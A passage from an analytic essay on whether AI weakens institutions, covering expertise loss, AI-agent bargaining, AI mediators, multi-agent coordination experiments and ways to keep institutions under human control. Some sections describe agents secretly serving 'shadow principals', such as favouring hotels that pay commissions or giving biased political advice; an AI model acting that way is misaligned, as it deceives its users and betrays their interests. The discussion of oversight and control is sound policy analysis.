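The claim about everyday dealings comes from a century of sociology, much of it theory and close observation rather than measurement. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of the March of Dimes, an American charity that began by fighting polio and turned to preventing birth defects after the vaccine succeeded. A system designed only to fight polio cheaply would have had no reason to do so. But not every institution depends on people meeting. In the Javanese villages Olken studied, government audits did more to protect road money than better-attended meetings did.

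There is some evidence that AI erodes expertise. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which office workers who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it. Such self-reports are weak evidence of lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provided stronger evidence the same year by examining colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% before the centres introduced AI to 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients could explain part of the fall.

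Hartzog and Silbey's further claim that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas is now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which many of its agents had worked out together. But more capable AI could make the loss of expertise worse, because a hospital or law firm has less reason to train juniors if AI does their work well.

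Their example about decisions is a Dutch case in which the authorities, relying partly on risk-scoring software, falsely accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud. The parents had little chance to find out why the software had picked them. Officials and judges also failed them. Officials demanded full repayment for small errors, and judges upheld those demands for years. Journalists, members of parliament and the parents themselves eventually exposed the injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The case supports the view that institutions need people who can contest a decision, but it doesn't support the view that institutions work well until AI arrives.

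The claim about isolation goes furthest beyond the evidence. Hartzog and Silbey write that every minute people spend seeking comfort from a machine displaces time they could spend with others, but participants who gave up AI in Zhao and colleagues' study saw only slightly more of other people. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes extra work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received it from a colleague, 54% came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. AI could therefore damage relations between colleagues who meet as often as before, although someone who sent careless work done without AI would probably lose respect too.

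No published study appears to have followed institutions over time to see whether using AI made them less legitimate or slower to change. The conclusion also assumes that institutions can't learn to control how they use AI, but Hartzog and Silbey themselves describe universities that resisted a similar pressure. When companies offered law schools cheap legal databases on condition that students trained on them, universities built free public ones.

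### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that any claim about AI destroying institutions needs a baseline. In the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objected that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with ideal institutions rather than real ones. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, usually has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

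An invented example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 100 tenants have good claims against their landlords. Ten have lawyers and win 90% of the time, while the other 90 have no help and win 20% of the time, for a total of 27 wins. If AI raises the chance of winning to 50% for those 90, the total rises to 54. Even if five of the ten then replace their lawyers with AI, about 52 tenants still win. But these numbers cover only the first few years. If fewer young lawyers get the practice they need to become good judges, the courts may get worse later. Hartzog and Silbey worry about this kind of slow harm.

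The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks AI is speeding up a decline that began long before it, and calls it "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". His main example is the New York Times in 2020, when reporters with no authority over the opinion pages demanded a say in them and the opinion editor lost his job. Horwitz sees this as a loss of respect for roles and rules. The example can also be read differently, because the reporters thought they were defending the newspaper's standards.

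Union membership and trust in government fell long before ChatGPT, which fits Horwitz's view of the decline. But this history can't show that AI is now speeding it up. Researchers could test this by checking whether courts or universities that adopted AI early lost public trust faster than similar ones that adopted it late.

Restricting AI could stop most of the damage if AI is the main cause, but would mainly delay it if AI only adds to other causes. Refusing a new technology can also harm an institution. Horwitz recalls that New York typesetters went on strike to resist computers and helped put four newspapers out of business.

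### Cheap bargaining

Suppose a factory gains £2 million a year from a process whose fumes do £3 million of harm to 10,000 residents, or £300 each. If the law allows the fumes, each resident could pay the factory £250 to stop, for a total of £2.5 million, and everyone would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts this way if bargaining cost nothing. But finding the residents, agreeing on shares and collecting the money might cost more than the £1 million the deal is worth, so governments make rules instead.

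*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could make bargaining almost free. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines a delivery lorry's agent paying a "clean air fee" to use a street where a child has asthma, and neighbours' agents clearing the road at no charge for a woman in labour. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a "digital union" almost instantly and demand a single price.

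The tenants with the broken boiler could each promise to sign if eleven others did, and agents could turn those promises into binding contracts. The tenants then wouldn't need to know or trust each other, which is a good reason to doubt that collective action will always depend on social ties as much as it has so far.

But an agent can bargain only with what its owner has. If residents have a legal right to clean air, the factory must pay them at least £3 million to keep polluting, which is more than it gains, so the fumes stop. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay at least £2 million to stop it, or £200 each, which people who have lost their wages may not be able to spare. The fumes would then continue, however well the residents' agents negotiated.

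Krier accepts that someone must decide who initially holds which rights, and he would leave this to democratic politics. He also wants courts to enforce the contracts AI agents make, public money to pay for poor people's agents, and equal votes, not money, to settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. His scheme would replace some regulators and planners, but it would still need elections, courts and taxes.

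In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a way of organising relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. They reject the idea that AI will lead to a bureaucracy without people.

Easy communication also doesn't make people honest about what they want. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software could combine these into one offer at a common price. He thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating, but a homeowner could. Suppose the developer will pay up to £30,000 each to ten homeowners, all of whom must agree. Nine would accept £10,000 and the tenth wants £20,000, so the common price is £20,000. If the tenth claims to want £28,000, the deal still goes through and she gets £8,000 more. Krier proposes taxing people on the values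 they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but requires an authority that can collect the tax.

This problem occurs in bargaining generally. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee that every worthwhile deal gets made without an outside subsidy. Obadia (2026), writing for ARIA, a British government research agency, hopes for agents that can verify as well as negotiate. An agent could easily verify that a lorry's fee had been paid. Verifying how much a quiet street is worth to someone would be much harder, and might require access to her private life.

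### AI that helps people agree

An AI mediator serves a whole group instead of one member. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described one in *Science*. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a divisive question. The system drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each person would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall predicted ranking. It then revised that statement in response to the participants' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were fellow participants, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is better than a trained professional.

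In 2025 Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, including Tessler, trained language models to stand in for particular people in this sort of exercise rather than help them take part. They counted a substitute as successful if the process reached an equivalent outcome, and found that such training was feasible.

Even if AI representatives reached the same outcome as the people they represent, those people would lose part of what they gain from deliberating. A man who argues about immigration for an hour may change his mind, or discover that a neighbour shares his view and might help with a campaign. If his agent attends instead, he misses both chances, and the agent represents the opinions he had beforehand. AI mediators are easier to reconcile with Hartzog and Silbey's concerns than representatives are, because participants still have to read and answer one another. But agreeing on a statement is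 easier than agreeing on who should pay, and Tessler's participants had no money or power to divide.

### Whose side the agent is on

A representative could serve someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also pursue. For instance, an agent that books hotels might favour hotels that pay its maker a commission, and its user would have trouble noticing. The economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent that can search every hotel site is harder for any one site to influence.

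Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, since customers can switch to better ones. That should work for a hotel booking, where a customer can check the price elsewhere. It would work less well for political advice, because someone who votes on a biased agent's advice may never find out about the bias.

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, thinks personal AI representatives would not be enough even if they were perfectly loyal. He points out that companies and governments will have AI representatives too, and could pay for more computing power. People have always faced opponents with better lawyers, but a clever individual could sometimes outwit those lawyers because they were human. If a company's AI is far more capable than a citizen's, he expects the citizen to lose.

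There is early evidence that the choice of agent matters. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents haggle over consumer goods, and buyers and sellers got noticeably different deals depending on which model represented them. It is less clear how much extra computing power would help, though it would probably help more in a complicated lawsuit than in haggling over a used car. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and thinks capable agents will become so cheap that wealth will matter little.

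A customer can get the smaller share of a deal and still be better off. Suppose each deal between a company and a customer creates £100 of value, and the company gets £70 of it because it has a better AI agent. The customer still gains £30. But across a million customers, the company gains £70 million, some of which it can spend on better agents or on changing the law. The danger is that customers will gain from every deal but have less and less say over the rules their agents bargain under.

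Kulveit also thinks a company's agents will coordinate more easily because they share one owner and one set of goals, whereas a million citizens' agents each answer to a different person. He still wants people to have representatives, but thinks they also need a state committed to strengthening its citizens' power.

### Separate agents and shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents coordinate when each works for a different person. It compared one agent that served everyone with separate agents that could message each other, across 77 scenarios and up to five AI models. The users' requests competed for a limited resource but left room for compromise. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, so each booking meant moving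 another patient's appointment.

The separate agents did worse on average in every setting. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 and the best results the researchers got by changing the agents' instructions or adding a leader.

| What people shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with new rules or a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible result) | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
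| Queue for adding code to a project (share of the best possible result) | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments (urgent patient booked in time and the other patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 95% |

With four users, 82% of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol took some action on the computing budget, compared with 25% with sixteen users. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, although the pattern resembles free riding. Results improved when they added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value.

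In a fourth setting, where people's agents placed group food orders or booked trips, some agents acted too soon. One person made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message reached it before it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. A single agent honoured these requests about twice as often as the groups did. When the researchers blocked agents from checking out until they had read their messages, 73% of the Opus 5 groups that had failed succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% of those that tried again without the change.

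These results don't show that one AI should represent everyone. The single agent had an advantage because it saw all the requests, and people with opposing interests, such as a landlord and a tenant, might refuse to share so much with it. Whoever controlled such an agent would also have great power over its users. The researchers decided how much each job was worth, but in politics people disagree about how much different goals are worth.

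In these experiments, separate agents often did better than a single agent once they had clear procedures or someone in charge. Institutions are made up of rules and roles like these. The researchers supplied the rules, but in a society of personal AI representatives, people would have to agree on who writes them.

Agents built on the same model can also fail by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs remained, and one option could complete six while another could complete two. When the agents all saw the same record of a past success, those using one model all chose the larger option in all 24 trials, completing six jobs when eight were possible. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number and sent those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller option. This would complete about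 7.4 jobs on average if all the others chose the larger one.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem with traffic. Agents that received the same warning crowded onto the same road, and groups that included people spent less time in total. In one comparison with many agents, the human drivers averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. If a few companies supply most people's representatives, their users could lose out in the same way, for example if every agent sold the same shares on the same morning.

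### Keeping institutions in human hands

If personal AI representatives need shared rules, people need a way to control those rules. Once AI had replaced the police officers and officials who might refuse illegal orders, a court or parliament would need direct control over something the government depends on, such as authorisation for the systems that run the police or collect taxes.

A small precedent comes from ICANN, which coordinates web addresses and keeps a master key that protects them from forgery. ICANN can use the key at either of two sites, but only if at least three of that site's seven volunteer keyholders take part. The volunteers' power comes from the keys they hold, not from any work they do. Staff could presumably drill open the safes, so the arrangement also depends on outsiders noticing and objecting.

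**Citizens' assemblies.** An assembly brings together people chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. In March 2024 about 450 Taiwanese people discussed online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities, and within months parliament passed a law that made platforms check who was paying for advertisements. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for AI. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, though the company decided what to do with them. The project is a partial exception to the historian Jill Lepore's complaint, quoted by Hartzog and Silbey, that ordinary people never helped to draft a constitution for AI.

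Governments can ignore assemblies too. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", then rejected three of them outright and weakened others. In a world without human labour, an assembly would keep its influence only if the law required its consent for decisions such as retraining the AI system that ran the police, and if the system itself wouldn't accept retraining without that consent. Choosing members by lot would help, because nobody could bribe them years in advance. The members would also need advice from AI that neither the government nor the system's maker controlled.

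**Reserved human roles.** Some laws require a person to make or review certain decisions. European data protection law, for instance, limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 benefit claims, and an official who signs each refusal catches one error in ten. The official corrects two, and the other 18 people still don't get the money they are owed.

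Hartzog and Silbey discuss a stricter standard from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson. It requires clear human accountability and people who can verify that the system works, and it rules out AI where its use would make a bureaucracy less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that organisations under pressure to save money would follow it. Supervisors could test officials by slipping known errors into their work, and give more time or training to those who miss them.

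Once AI does a job better than people, accuracy will no longer be a good reason to keep a person in it. The case for reserving a role for people will then be strongest where its purpose is to give consent or limit power, as with voting, serving on a jury or authorising force. Such roles would stay effective only if people could refuse without losing their income, and if their refusal stopped the decision.

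**Measures of human influence.** Measuring people's influence could provide a warning if they are gradually losing it. Political scientists have tried to measure it, but the results are hard to interpret. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 American policy questions with opinion polls and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Other researchers later pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way slightly more often, 53% of the time.

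Agreement between policy and public opinion is also the wrong thing to measure if AI runs the government, because even a benevolent system could give people what they wanted for years while they lost any ability to overrule it. Drills would be a better test. For example, a city could switch off the AI in its benefits office for a week to see whether staff could still pay claims, or a parliament could order a change to an automated tax system and check that it was made.

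People in power may interfere with a measure that embarrasses them. In 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office, which then understated inflation for years. If human labour were no longer needed, a measure would remain useful only if an independent body produced it and bad results had automatic consequences. For example, a bad result could suspend any further transfer of decisions to AI until people had passed the drill.

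Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they ask how to make testing faster without losing its purpose, whereas some people expect AI to displace the trials and others accept slow trials as unavoidable. They also criticise people who protect existing arrangements for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

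Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also calls for large, coordinated investments in institutions that were "already creaking before AI arrived". RadicalxChange similarly argues that organisations and governments must adapt before a new technology brings benefits, an idea it calls "reverse alignment", and reports that 27 experts have joined its founding coalition.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. This is plausible while people run the organisations, and the slower pace gives reformers time. If AI later runs them, this limit will weaken, and people will have to rely on the powers they have already secured. Reforms that give people a legal veto, a share of the income from AI or control over its authorisation keys would then matter more than faster drug trials, which would still be useful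 but wouldn't help anyone remove a government.

The best time to win such powers is while employers and governments still need people's work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how workers won the vote, they used a temporary threat to gain a lasting right. Nurses, tax officials and programmers could try the same now by striking for a say in how AI replaces them, as well as for better pay. Their AI assistants could draft the demands, but the strike would still depend on enough colleagues walking out together.
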